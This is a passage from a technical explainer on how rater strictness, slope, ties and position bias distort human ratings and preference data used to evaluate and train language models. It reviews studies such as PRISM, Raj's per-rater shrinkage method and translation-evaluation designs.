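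It is also unclear whether Rater 10 was the one making mistakes. The three severe raters were also the three whose scores did not cluster at 7. They may have been unreasonably harsh or may have been reading more carefully than the others, and the model would give the same estimates in either case.

### Whether separate scales can rank the summarizers

The most serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model 19 times, once for each summarizer. Each fit contains only that summarizer's outputs, and most of those had a single rater. Only 371 summaries had more than one rater, about 20 per fit, which is very few for connecting up to 15 raters. They also rely on links between raters who scored different summaries of the same article, but each fit contains only one of the article's 19 summaries, so those links are lost.

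Each fit also estimates six thresholds per rater from an average of about 22 summaries, and most raters seldom used the low grades. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that many of their centrality estimates may be noisy. McManus and colleagues instead estimated one set of three thresholds for all their examiners. Even in their much larger dataset, the examiners formed 19 unlinked groups when marks from two successive rounds of the exam were used.

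Separate fits have no common zero, even with plenty of data. Strictness in logits is only relative, like offsets in points, so the software has to set the zero by convention, for example by setting the raters' average strictness to zero.

Suppose summarizer A has a true quality of 1.0 logits and its two raters have strictnesses of 0 and 1. Summarizer B has a true quality of 0.5, and its raters have strictnesses of −1 and 0. If we fit the model to A's data alone and set its raters' average strictness to zero, their strictnesses and A's estimated quality each fall by 0.5, so A scores 0.5. Doing the same with B's data raises its raters' strictnesses and its estimated quality by 0.5, so B scores 1.0. The worse summarizer ranks higher because its raters were more lenient, which is the error the adjustment should have removed. The other common convention sets the average quality of the outputs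 to zero, which would give every summarizer the same average and leave nothing to rank.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not report which convention they used. Ranking the summarizers would be defensible if the same raters had graded all of them and each rater had been equally strict with every summarizer. But the paper's estimates of a single rater's strictness vary from one summarizer to the next. If those differences are real, the zero point changes between fits, and if they are noise, they can still affect the ranking.

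Separate scales can be aligned. Sachdeva and Boudol had one scale from human raters and another from AI models, and they shifted one until a question common to both had the same difficulty on each. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe no such step. They tried a version of the model with a term for the summarizer but could not estimate it, probably because each summary belongs to only one summarizer. Raising a summarizer's term by one logit and lowering all its summaries by one logit would therefore fit the scores equally well.

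A single model fit to all 19 summarizers wouldn't need that term. It would estimate one strictness per rater and one quality per summary, and the analyst could average the qualities by summarizer. Without such an analysis, the new ranking is weak evidence that the human-feedback models were better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept and want them tested on more ratings and more criteria.

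### What the model assumes and how to check it

The model assumes that each output has one underlying quality, which affects its scores on every criterion. A summary that is perfectly accurate but misses the point of the article doesn't fit this assumption well. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that scores on their four criteria rose and fell together, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. Some of that consistency arises because the rubric invites raters to base the overall score on the other three. The model also assumes that the four scores are independent after accounting for quality and the other terms. If the overall score mostly repeats the others, the model counts the same evidence more than once, and its quality estimates appear more certain than they should.

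The model also requires strictness to be additive, meaning that a rater is equally strict, in logits, with every output and on every criterion. A rater who is harsh only about invented facts violates this assumption. Mignemi and colleagues note that constant strictness may be unrealistic when raters treat some subjects differently from others. They add that even models with terms for each rater's use of the scale often assume that all raters are equally consistent. McManus and colleagues warn that their percentages may be inaccurate because their analysis could not include interactions between particular examiners and candidates.

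Analysts look for violations by comparing each actual score with the score the model predicts. If the model predicts an average of 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the rater gives a 2, the standardized residual is (2 − 4.2) / 0.8 = −2.75. Squaring these residuals and averaging them over all of a rater's scores gives a fit statistic that should be close to 1. A high value means the rater's scores are more erratic than the model allows, and a low value means they are suspiciously predictable. A common version gives more weight to more informative scores. In the physicians' exam, about 3% of examiners were above 1.5 on that version and another 3% were below 0.5. The candidates fitted less well, probably because some were, for example, good at cardiology and poor at neurology.

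*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a version with shared thresholds to human ratings of summaries. It adds checks on whether the estimates are precise enough to tell good summaries from bad ones and whether raters use all five grades. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, advise checking the fit and the links between raters before interpreting any results, because problems with either can make the adjusted scores invalid.

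Researchers disagree about what to do when the model fits poorly. In the Rasch tradition, as Sachdeva and Boudol explain it, the analyst should treat misfit as information about the raters, the criteria or the concept being measured, rather than change the model to suit the data. Others add terms to the model, such as a separate slope for each rater. This can describe raters better, but it requires more data, and the OpenAI ratings were already too sparse for a simpler model.

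### When the correction adds error

A correction is an estimate, so it can make scores less accurate. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, tested this with simulated medical exams in which they knew every student's true score. Each group of examiners scored only its own students, but most examiners also scored a few shared videos, which linked the groups. In the scenarios where one school's examiners were stricter, its students were also better, so the raw averages hid the difference in strictness.

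In a typical exam with 12 tasks, the adjustment removed 71% of the error when the schools' standards differed by 20% of the scale. At a difference of 10% it removed 44%, and at 5% it removed 17%. When the schools had the same standard, the adjusted scores had 2% more error than the raw ones, and in an exam with 18 tasks they had 42% more. The scores had so much random variation that the adjustment could estimate a difference where none existed, and subtracting it added error. Yeates and McCray recommend keeping the raw scores unless the difference in standards is at least about 10% of the scale, which would be 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Shrinking the estimates first would reduce the risk of adding error.

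Estimates of strictness are also useful for managing raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters for retraining, although a percentile rule always flags someone in a large pool, even if every rater is good. McManus and colleagues advise against telling examiners that they are strict if the exam board plans to adjust the marks. A stable bias is easy to correct, but examiners who try to compensate for it become harder to predict. McManus and colleagues lean toward pairing a strict examiner with a lenient one instead, so that the raw marks can be used without adjustment.

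## Strictness in preference data and reward models

A rater model has to estimate each person's strictness before it can remove it, and the estimate may be poor. Comparisons remove a rater's offset without estimating it, because a harsh rater holds both answers to the same standard and the better one should still win. Exam researchers have made this case for comparing essays instead of marking them. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, note that when a group of judges gives absolute marks, the marks show how lenient or severe each judge is. Developers train most reward models on comparisons, so a rater's offset should matter when scoring finished systems but not when training reward models. Several other rating habits can still distort comparisons.

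### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose one rater privately scores answers A and B and picks the one with the higher score. If both scores follow the earlier equation with a slope, the choice depends only on the difference:

score of A − score of B = slope × (quality of A − quality of B) + noise

The offset drops out, however large it was, and nobody had to estimate it. The slope stays. In the Bradley-Terry model it multiplies the reward gap:

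P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (r(A) − r(B))))

With a one-point gap in A's favor, a rater prefers A 73% of the time at the usual slope of 1, 88% at a slope of 2, and 62% at a slope of 0.5. Liu and colleagues discuss models that estimate such a parameter, called rationality, for each rater.

A standard reward model has no such parameter and fits one set of rewards to everybody's choices. Suppose half the raters have a slope of 0.5, half have a slope of 2, and A is truly three points better. The low-slope raters prefer A 82% of the time and the high-slope raters almost always do, so A wins 91% of the choices overall. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices puts A only 2.3 points ahead. The distortion is worse when different raters label different kinds of answers. If hurried raters label the medical answers and careful raters label the code, the model will give good and bad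 medical answers nearly the same reward.

Many comparison forms let raters call a tie, but raters differ in how small a difference must be to count as one. If two raters both see A as better by 0.3, the one with a cutoff of 0.2 will pick A and the one with a cutoff of 0.5 will call it a tie. Raters also differ in where they draw the line between "better" and "much better".

Analysts who turn ratings into comparisons have to choose how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point slider and used a tie threshold of 5 points when they ranked the chatbots. If the threshold is the same for everyone, a rater whose scores run from 60 to 75 will produce many more ties than one whose scores run from 10 to 95, even if they agree on which answers are better.

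Subtracting one score from another also leaves a rater's personal tastes in place. If a rater adds 0.2 points for every extra hundred words, an answer that is 200 words longer keeps its 0.4-point advantage. In PRISM, longer answers tended to score higher and refusals lower, although Kirk and colleagues could explain only 6% of the variation in scores with traits of this kind.

Comparisons may strengthen such tastes. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, argues that seeing two answers together amplifies minor differences in tone or style. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for answers shown in pairs and for answers shown alone. The two sets of scores were inconsistent for 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities in the two situations. The figure probably overstates how often raters reversed their view,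 because a small change in a score can turn a tie into a preference.

### Raters who favor one side

Comparisons also introduce an offset of their own, because some raters tend to click the answer on the left (or on the right) whatever it contains. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, add a term for this habit:

preference for left over right = quality of left − quality of right + rater's position bias + noise

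They assume that the last bias term is zero for most people and search for the exceptions, with a method that aims to keep false accusations to about 10% of the raters it flags. They applied it to four crowdsourced datasets, none of which involved AI answers:

| Task | Raters | Flagged for position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Which person looks older | 94 | 17 |
| Which text is harder to read | 346 | 6 |
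| Which university is more attractive | 340 | 36 |
| Which image has better quality (one image set) | up to 342 | 20 |

In the age task, three of the 17 raters clicked the same side every time. Others favored one side less consistently, such as one who clicked left 90 times and right 270 times. In the image task, 13 of the 20 raters always clicked left because the platform had selected the left button by default, so a lazy worker could accept it.

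Click counts alone don't identify these raters. In the reading task, two people each clicked left all six times, but the method flagged only one. The flagged rater's choices matched the overall ranking three times, while the other's matched it five times, so the second person may just have had the better text on the left each time. Correcting for the flagged raters put some faces of similar age in an order closer to that of their true ages.

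Raters' habit of picking the first answer only adds noise if a platform orders answers at random, but it favors the newest model if that model's answer always appears first. If raters pick the first answer regardless of content in 10% of comparisons, two equally good answers will split 55 to 45, and a reward model will score the first one 0.2 points higher.

### When the offset comes back

Some developers build their pairs from ratings of single answers. If rater i scored A and rater j scored B, and both have a slope of 1, the difference is

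score of A − score of B = (offset of i − offset of j) + (quality of A − quality of B) + noise

When different raters score responses A and B, their offsets for strictness or leniency don't cancel. Suppose the offsets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and A is truly 0.3 points better. The difference between two random raters' offsets has a standard deviation of 0.71 points, so B gets the higher score 34% of the time even if the scores have no other noise. Without that noise, a single rater scoring both responses would always put A ahead, because the same offset applies to both scores.

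When different people score the two answers in a preference pair, differences in their strictness can cause the wrong answer to be marked as preferred. If the platform assigned answers to raters at random, these errors go in both directions, so the reward model learns smaller gaps between answers, but neither system gains an advantage. If lenient raters graded most of one system's answers, the errors favor that system, as they do in a ranking by average scores. A developer can avoid these errors by pairing only answers that the same person scored.

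### Side-by-side grading of translations

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested what raters do differently when they see two outputs together. Professional translators evaluated Chinese-to-English and English-to-German news translations in three ways. They marked major and minor errors in a single translation, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two translations without marking errors, using a five-option scale that allowed ties.

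| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

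The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Marking errors side by side improved agreement most, and this seems to be in large part because each translator treated repeated errors more consistently. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same mistake, a translator marked it the same way in both about a quarter of the time when seeing them separately and two thirds of the time when seeing them side by side. In English–German, the rate rose from 40% to 78%. With separate grading, a mistake that both systems made could count against only one of them, which creates a false difference between the systems and helps explain why ties were so rare.

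We can learn little about strictness from these gains, because the study design had already controlled for most of it. The same three translators evaluated every translation of a document in all three formats, as Riley and colleagues recommend. Song and colleagues also rescaled each rater's error scores to a common mean and spread. Seeing two translations together therefore improved agreement mainly by reducing noise.

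Differences in strictness between raters did not shrink when they graded two translations side by side. In English–German, the standard deviation of the raters' error counts was 46% of the average count when they graded one translation at a time and 50% when they graded two. In Chinese–English, the spread nearly doubled, largely because of one translator who marked far more errors than the rest and whose segments the researchers left out of their main results. The remaining Chinese–English translators marked 43% more major accuracy errors when grading side by side than when grading one translation at a time, and far fewer minor errors of most kinds. A rater's strictness can therefore depend on the format, and an estimate from single ratings may not apply to paired ones.

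All three formats produced the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of systems. In the tenth, choosing without marking errors reversed the order, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. The translators did the one-at-a-time work in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so experience may account for some of the improvement in agreement.

### Why miscalibrated scores can still beat rankings

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that keeping only the order in which each rater put the items, and discarding the scores, wastes information even when raters use the scale in unknown and different ways. They assume only that each rater gives better items higher scores. Raters can otherwise be harsh, generous, or erratic in how far apart they place their scores, and the result holds even if an adversary chooses how each rater uses the scale to make the method fail.

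The simplest case has two items and two reviewers, and chance decides who scores which item. Neither reviewer has compared anything, so the rankings are empty and the best one can do with them is toss a coin. Wang and Shah's method favors the item with the higher score, but only with a certain probability:

P(choose the higher-scored item) = (1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

Other formulas for w also work, as long as w stays below 1 and rises with the gap between the scores. Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, give an example in which the items are truly worth 4 and 7. Reviewer 1 would score them 1 and 5, and reviewer 2 would score them 6 and 8. Two things can happen:

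- Reviewer 1 gets the worse item and reviewer 2 the better one. The scores are 1 and 8, the gap is 7, and the method picks the better item 94% of the time.
- Reviewer 2 gets the worse item and reviewer 1 the better one. The scores are 6 and 5, so the worse item has the higher score. The gap is only 1, and the method picks the better item 25% of the time.

The two cases are equally likely, so the method is right 59% of the time. Always choosing the higher score would be right only half the time here. The method works because leniency adds to the true difference when the lenient reviewer gets the better item and counteracts it when they get the worse one. Larger gaps are therefore more trustworthy than small ones, even if nobody knows who is lenient. This depends on assigning items to reviewers at random. If the lenient reviewer always got the worse item, a large gap would be misleading.

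Wang and Shah also prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss in this setting, and that averaging the scores of many reviewers can't guarantee them either. These results concern the worst case. Averaging does well when raters' quirks are modest, and their randomized method can make more mistakes than a simpler rule. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated reviewers, the method made about 25% fewer mistakes than a coin toss, while trusting the higher score would have made none. When one reviewer added a full point to every score, the method made about 9% fewer mistakes than a coin toss, and trusting the higher score did no better than the coin.

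The proof and the translation study are compatible. The proof shows that scores contain information that rankings lack, and the study shows that people judge more consistently when they see both items. A developer can get both benefits by asking one rater to score two answers side by side, which cancels the rater's offset and records the size of the difference. A developer who only has pairs scored by different raters can still give more weight to the pairs with large gaps, provided the assignment was random.

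It is less clear how far the proof applies to AI feedback, because it assumes that raters' scores match how they would rank the items. Wang and Shah have in mind careful work like peer review, and they exclude crowdsourced tasks where people spend little time on each item. In the study by Song and colleagues, even professional translators' one-at-a-time scores and side-by-side choices agreed on only about 55% of segment pairs, counting ties.

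### Ratings in the PRISM dataset

If ratings are worth keeping, the developer has to deal with the offsets in them. PRISM is now commonly used for testing because it identifies each rater by a stable code and contains dozens of scores from most of them. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalized models, notes that few datasets have the features this requires.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Each participant held up to six conversations with chatbots and chose the topics. In the opening turn, up to four of 21 models answered the same prompt, and the participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant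 scored two of its answers. This produced 68,371 scored answers, about 46 per person. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted the participants' own opinions.

A developer can pair PRISM scores from the same rater, which removes that rater's offset. Scores from different people are harder to compare, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. An average of 55 from one participant and 75 from another doesn't prove that the first is stricter, because they wrote their own prompts. Someone who asks about abortion may get more refusals than someone who asks for recipes, and refusals lower the score. Participants also continue each conversation with the model they liked best in it. An offset estimated from PRISM therefore mixes strictness with the difficulty of the person's questions and the quality of the answers they got.

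### How much to trust a rater's estimated offset

Subtracting all of a rater's estimated strictness can add error, as the simulated medical exams showed. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who found adjusting for reviewers "significantly harmful" in general. Conference reviewers score few papers each, so their estimated offsets are mostly noise. Shrinkage subtracts only a fraction of the estimate, and a short calculation gives the right fraction.

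Let d be the distance between a rater's true offset and the average offset, and let τ² be the variance of d across raters. The estimate from the rater's own scores is d + e, where e is sampling error with variance V. If we multiply the estimate by a weight ω between 0 and 1, our error is

ω(d + e) − d = ωe − (1 − ω)d

Sampling error has nothing to do with the rater's true offset, so the expected squared error is

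ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ²

Ignoring the rater's data (ω = 0) gives an error of τ², and trusting it fully (ω = 1) gives an error of V. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

The expected squared error is then τ²V / (τ² + V), which is smaller than both τ² and V. This is the same ratio as the 62.5% in the earlier example of raters who each judged 100 items. For an average of n ratings, V is the noise variance divided by n, so the weight rises with every rating.

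*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated these quantities for PRISM. True offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points on the slider (a variance of 115.7), and the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. With five ratings from one person, V is 23.5² / 5 = 110, and the weight is 0.51. If those five scores average 20 points below what the reward model predicts for a typical rater, the best guess is that this person scores about 10 points lower than others.

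Slopes can be shrunk in the same way, but they are harder to estimate. Their sampling variance is the noise variance divided by n times the variance of the reward scores the rater saw. Raj puts the variance of true slopes at 26.2. If the reward scores have a variance of 1, the weights are:

| Ratings from one rater | Weight on the rater's own offset | Weight on the rater's own slope |
|---|---|---|
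| 5 | 51% | 19% |
| 20 | 81% | 49% |
| 46 (PRISM average) | 91% | 69% |

### Correcting reward-model scores for each rater

Raj's method, whose name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, applies this to the output of a reward model. "Empirical Bayes" means that the analyst estimates the spread of true offsets and slopes from the data instead of assuming it. The procedure has six steps:

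1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons. Raj used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, and 26,876 pairs from PRISM.
2. For each rater, fit a line that predicts the person's scores from the reward model's scores. The line gives a slope and an offset.
3. Estimate how much the true slopes vary by subtracting the variance due to luck, as with the approval rates earlier, and use zero if the result is negative. Do the same for the offsets.
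4. Average the slopes over all raters, giving more weight to the precise ones, and do the same for the offsets.
5. Pull each rater's slope and offset toward these averages, using the weight ω.
6. To predict how a rater would score a new answer, put the reward model's score through that rater's line.

The reward model stays as it was, and the correction takes almost no computing power. Raj tested it on the 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings, fitting the lines on four fifths of each person's scores and predicting the remaining fifth. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss, in slider points:

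| Prediction | Error | Change from one common line |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% better |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each rater their own line, and shrinkage adds the remaining 0.4 points. This fits the table of weights, because the typical participant gave enough ratings that their offset needed little shrinking.

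Offsets matter far more than slopes in these data. Correcting only offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Correcting offsets still reduced the error when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they were unrelated to the answers. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing whether a person usually scores around 55 or around 75, which requires no information about the answers.

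We can check the size of the gain with the formulas above. Correcting an offset with the best weight reduces the expected squared error by ωτ², from τ² to τ²V / (τ² + V). For a rater with 46 ratings, the reduction is 0.91 × 115.7, or about 105. Subtracting 105 from 25.52² and taking the square root gives 23.4, close to the observed 23.33. Raj uses a fuller version of this calculation to predict the gain from a short pilot. On PRISM and three other datasets, the prediction was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual improvement. A developer could use this prediction to decide whether the correction is worth making.

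The improvement fell from 8.58% to 5.88% when Raj used a harder test, holding out whole conversations instead of random scores. Random splitting leaves some answers from a conversation in the fitting data and others in the test, so a rater's line can partly capture how that conversation went. The drop supports the suspicion that PRISM offsets don't reflect strictness alone. P-GenRM, which groups raters into learned types, achieved 8.13% on the same test but requires more computation for each prediction.

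PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, allows a cleaner measure of strictness. Each of its 100 raters rated all 150 prompts once, so nobody's average depends on which topics they chose. Raj's correction reduced the error on this dataset by 9.66%, but offsets did not dominate in the same way. Correcting only offsets or only slopes made the predictions worse than using one line for all raters, while correcting both improved them.

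### Why the correction doesn't change which answer wins

The corrected reward model picked the rater's preferred answer in 68.34% of PRISM pairs, exactly as often as the uncorrected one. The correction multiplies both scores in a pair by the same slope and adds the same offset, so the higher-scoring answer stays higher as long as the slope is positive. For the same reason, a positive slope doesn't change which of ten answers scores highest. A negative slope would reverse the order, but only one of the 1,394 raters had one after shrinkage.

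The correction helps when the size of a score matters, but not when a developer only wants to know which of two answers a person prefers. Size matters in the Bradley-Terry loss, which penalizes a reward model more for confident mistakes than for narrow ones. The correction improved this loss by 5.7% on average, but the median pair hardly changed, so a minority of pairs produced the gain. Raj links the gain to raters with unusual offsets. That is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because an offset cancels when the same rater scored both answers. If every pair was scored this way, the gain must have come from the slopes.

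Raj also tested the rewards in reinforcement learning. Training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had drifted a certain distance from its starting point, while training on the corrected reward did not. The offset is again unlikely to be the cause, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which answers earn more. A slope changes how much the reward counts relative to the penalty for drifting, so a single slope for all raters might have prevented the collapse too.

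### Where the correction fails

The correction needs several ratings from each person. A rater with no ratings gets the common line. With about three ratings, the individual line made worse predictions than the common line, and it made better ones only from five ratings onward. In theory, the best weight never makes predictions worse on average, but this assumes that the analyst knows the variances, and a line fitted to three noisy points is unreliable. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five ratings. Without shrinkage, individual lines needed about 20 ratings to match the common line.

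On MultiPref, a dataset in which raters compare two answers on a five-point scale, the error fell by only 0.47%, although the pilot formula had predicted 18%. Raj's explanation is that the method assumes bell-shaped variation, which five ordered categories don't provide. The small improvement may also have a simpler cause. Most of the gain on PRISM came from correcting raters' offsets, but on MultiPref those offsets had already canceled when raters compared the two answers.

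The worst results came from a test of different base models, the language models from which developers build reward models. The correction raised the error by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B, but lowered it by 42% with Phi-3-medium. The data came from HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as helpfulness and verbosity, as five raters. The figures therefore don't measure differences between people. When Raj used real raters from PRISM and PluriHarms, the correction helped with all three reward models tested, including one built on a smaller Llama model.

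In both failures, the reward model's predictions fell within an unusually narrow range. A slope is hard to estimate when the scores it depends on barely vary, because its sampling variance grows as their spread shrinks. Raj observed this pattern but did not establish that it caused the losses. A developer can at least check the spread of the reward scores before fitting a line to them.

Even on PRISM, the correction made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1%) than using one common line for everyone. The raters most likely to be worse off by this comparison are those close to the average whose few scores happened to be low or high, because the correction moves them away from a line that already suited them. Raj is concerned about people with few ratings and truly unusual standards, and recommends a separate check on minority raters. Shrinkage pulls these people toward the majority,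 which makes their predictions worse than their own unshrunk lines would.

### Relabeling pairs and training again

Pair accuracy did rise in a separate experiment, in which Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel the preference pairs in PRISM. Raj then trained new language models on the relabeled pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. For people whose data was not used in training, pair accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points with Llama-3-8B in a single run. With Mistral-7B, it rose in all seven runs, by an average of 12.90 points.

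This is consistent with the proof that accuracy must stay the same, because the proof covers a fixed reward model whose scores pass through a rater's line. Here, changing the training labels produced a new model.

But correcting for strictness probably did not cause the improvement. Within one rater's pairs, the corrected and uncorrected rewards rank the answers the same way, so relabeling with either would give the same labels. Relabeling replaces the rater's own choice with the answer the reward model scores higher, which may help by reducing the effect of careless clicks and individual tastes. The gain also appeared on new people, for whom the method had no personal slope or offset. Relabeling the same pairs with the uncorrected rewards would show whether the correction for individual raters contributes anything.

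## Designing evaluations so that strictness cancels out

Rater models and shrinkage correct ratings after they are collected. A developer can avoid estimating strictness by planning for the same people to grade every model, with each person giving the same share of each model's ratings. Raters' offsets then cancel out of the differences between models, as they did in the emoji study. If raters also differ in slope, the design still measures the gap between two models, multiplied by the raters' average slope. The design requires no extra ratings, only a different assignment of responses to raters.

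### The error in a difference between two models

Suppose each model receives N ratings from J raters who split the work equally. A model's average score is then

average score = quality + average offset of its J raters + average noise

The noise here includes chance variation in quality from one output to the next. Averaging J independent offsets divides their variance by J, and averaging N noise terms divides theirs by N. If the two models have separate raters, their errors are independent and the variances add up:

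variance of the difference = 2 × (offset variance / J + noise variance / N)

If the same J raters grade both models, the average offset is the same number in both scores and drops out:

variance of the difference = 2 × noise variance / N

Suppose two models each receive 1,000 ratings from ten raters. The raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. If each model has its own raters, the difference between the two mean ratings has a variance of 2 × (0.25/10 + 1/1,000) = 0.052, which gives a standard error of about 0.23. The mean ratings of two equally good models would then differ by a quarter of a point or more about 27% of the time. If the same ten raters score both models, the offsets cancel, so the variance is 0.002 and the standard error is about 0.045.

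Shared raters can still disagree about which model they like. Suppose each rater has a separate taste for each model, with a standard deviation of 0.1, on top of their general strictness. Tastes don't cancel, so they add 2 × 0.01/10 = 0.002 to the variance and raise the standard error with shared raters from 0.045 to 0.063. The table gives the standard error for other numbers of raters, with tastes included throughout:

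| Raters per model | Separate raters, 1,000 ratings per model | Separate raters, 10,000 ratings per model | Shared raters, 1,000 ratings per model | Shared raters, 10,000 ratings per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.419 | 0.417 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 0.228 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.020 |

When each model has its own ten raters, collecting ten times as many ratings from them barely reduces the error. Nearly all of the error comes from the raters' offsets, and each rater's offset is the same in every rating they give, so only adding more raters can average the offsets out. Even a hundred separate raters per model do clearly worse than ten shared ones, and they would do worse than three shared ones if raters' tastes varied a little less.

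An analyst who treats the 2,000 ratings as independent will get a standard error of about 0.05 when the true one is 0.23. A test at the usual 5% level would then give a significant result about two thirds of the time, even if the two models were equally good.

When the same raters score every model, their strictness cancels out of comparisons between models, but it still shifts each model's average score. In the same example, one model's average has a standard error of 0.16 because the ten raters may be stricter or more lenient than raters in general. This uncertainty still affects a developer who releases any model that scores above a fixed threshold.

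### Handing out the work

Raters can overlap without doing equal shares of each model. In general, the offsets contribute

offset variance × sum over raters of (share of A's ratings − share of B's ratings)²

This is zero when every rater rates the same share of one model's outputs as of the other's. It stays small if the platform draws one of the ten shared raters at random for each rating. The standard error (ignoring tastes) is then about 0.049, close to the ideal 0.045. But if the platform sends out batches of 100 outputs from a single model, each batch to a randomly chosen rater, the standard error rises to about 0.22. That is nearly as large as if the two models had separate pools of raters, even though they share one. Putting both models' outputs into every batch solves this.

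Unequal workloads are less harmful, as long as each rater's share is the same for every model. Offsets still cancel, but the busiest rater's tastes count for more. If one fast rater does half the work and the other nine split the rest, the standard error rises from 0.063 to 0.087.

Using the same raters for two models is harder when the models arrive at different times. The newer model's raters then also need to grade some of the older model's outputs, because raters' standards change over time.

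### An experiment with translation rankings

Riley and colleagues tested choices like these on nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, most of them single sentences. The translations came from 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, which all translated the same 181 documents. Seven professional translators rated the German translations and six rated the Chinese. Three of them rated every system's version of each document, so the researchers could simulate a smaller study by keeping only the ratings selected by a given assignment rule. They usually simulated 250 studies for each combination of rule and study size.

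Nobody knows the true ranking of the systems, so the researchers measured whether a design produces consistent rankings when a study is repeated. Their measure, stable ranking probability, compares two simulated studies with the same design. The ranking is stable if every pair of systems that differs significantly in the first study has the same order in the second, even if the second difference isn't significant. The probability is the share of pairs of studies that meet this condition.

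This is stricter than the usual rank correlations, which easy cases dominate. The best German system averaged 0.81 error points per segment and the worst averaged 2.96, a difference almost any study can detect. Five of the systems fell between 1.05 and 1.18.

The measure has weaknesses. A study too small to find any significant difference passes automatically. A design in which one eccentric person grades everything would also be very stable, and the paper acknowledges that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one.

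The clearest result concerned grouping. The researchers compared three rules:

- No grouping, so a rater may receive more outputs from some systems than from others.
- Balanced systems, in which each rater grades equally many outputs from every system, possibly from different documents.
- Pseudo-side-by-side grouping, in which one rater grades all systems' versions of the same document, one at a time.

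Pseudo-side-by-side grouping roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings compared with no grouping, and greatly improved the stability of the Chinese ones. Balancing the systems achieved much of the gain because it makes the offsets cancel, as the formula above predicts. Keeping the document the same generally did better still. A rater may be stricter with legal texts than with chat messages, and grouping by document applies the same strictness to every system.

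German rankings were more stable when raters did equal shares of the work, but Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of it. The researchers attribute this to how the Chinese raters disagreed. Pairs of Chinese raters ranked the systems quite differently on a single document (an average rank correlation of 0.29) but similarly over all the documents they shared (0.85). The German figures were 0.40 and 0.69. A Chinese rater who sees many documents therefore reaches much the same ranking as a colleague would, while one who sees few adds noise.

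Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise. The Chinese result doesn't directly support that advice, but equal shares are the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know in advance how much the raters' tastes differ.

They also tried several ways of adjusting the scores. The best was the z-score, which subtracts the rater's mean from each score and divides the result by the rater's standard deviation. It helped modestly in balanced, grouped studies and more in studies without grouping. In Chinese, it could fully make up for the lack of grouping. Adjusting only the means helped slightly less. Z-scores have some use even when offsets cancel, because a rater who marks many errors has widely spread scores and would otherwise have more influence on the ranking.

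### When z-scores remove real differences

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest that ranks translation systems by human judgment, and it has long used z-scores. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, examined what happened to these scores as the contest changed. From 2017, the main ranking used scores from 0 to 100, which the organizers standardized by each rater's mean and standard deviation. Raters graded isolated sentences, and in 2018 almost every task of 100 sentences contained output from every system, so a rater's mean depended on the rater and hardly at all on which systems they saw.

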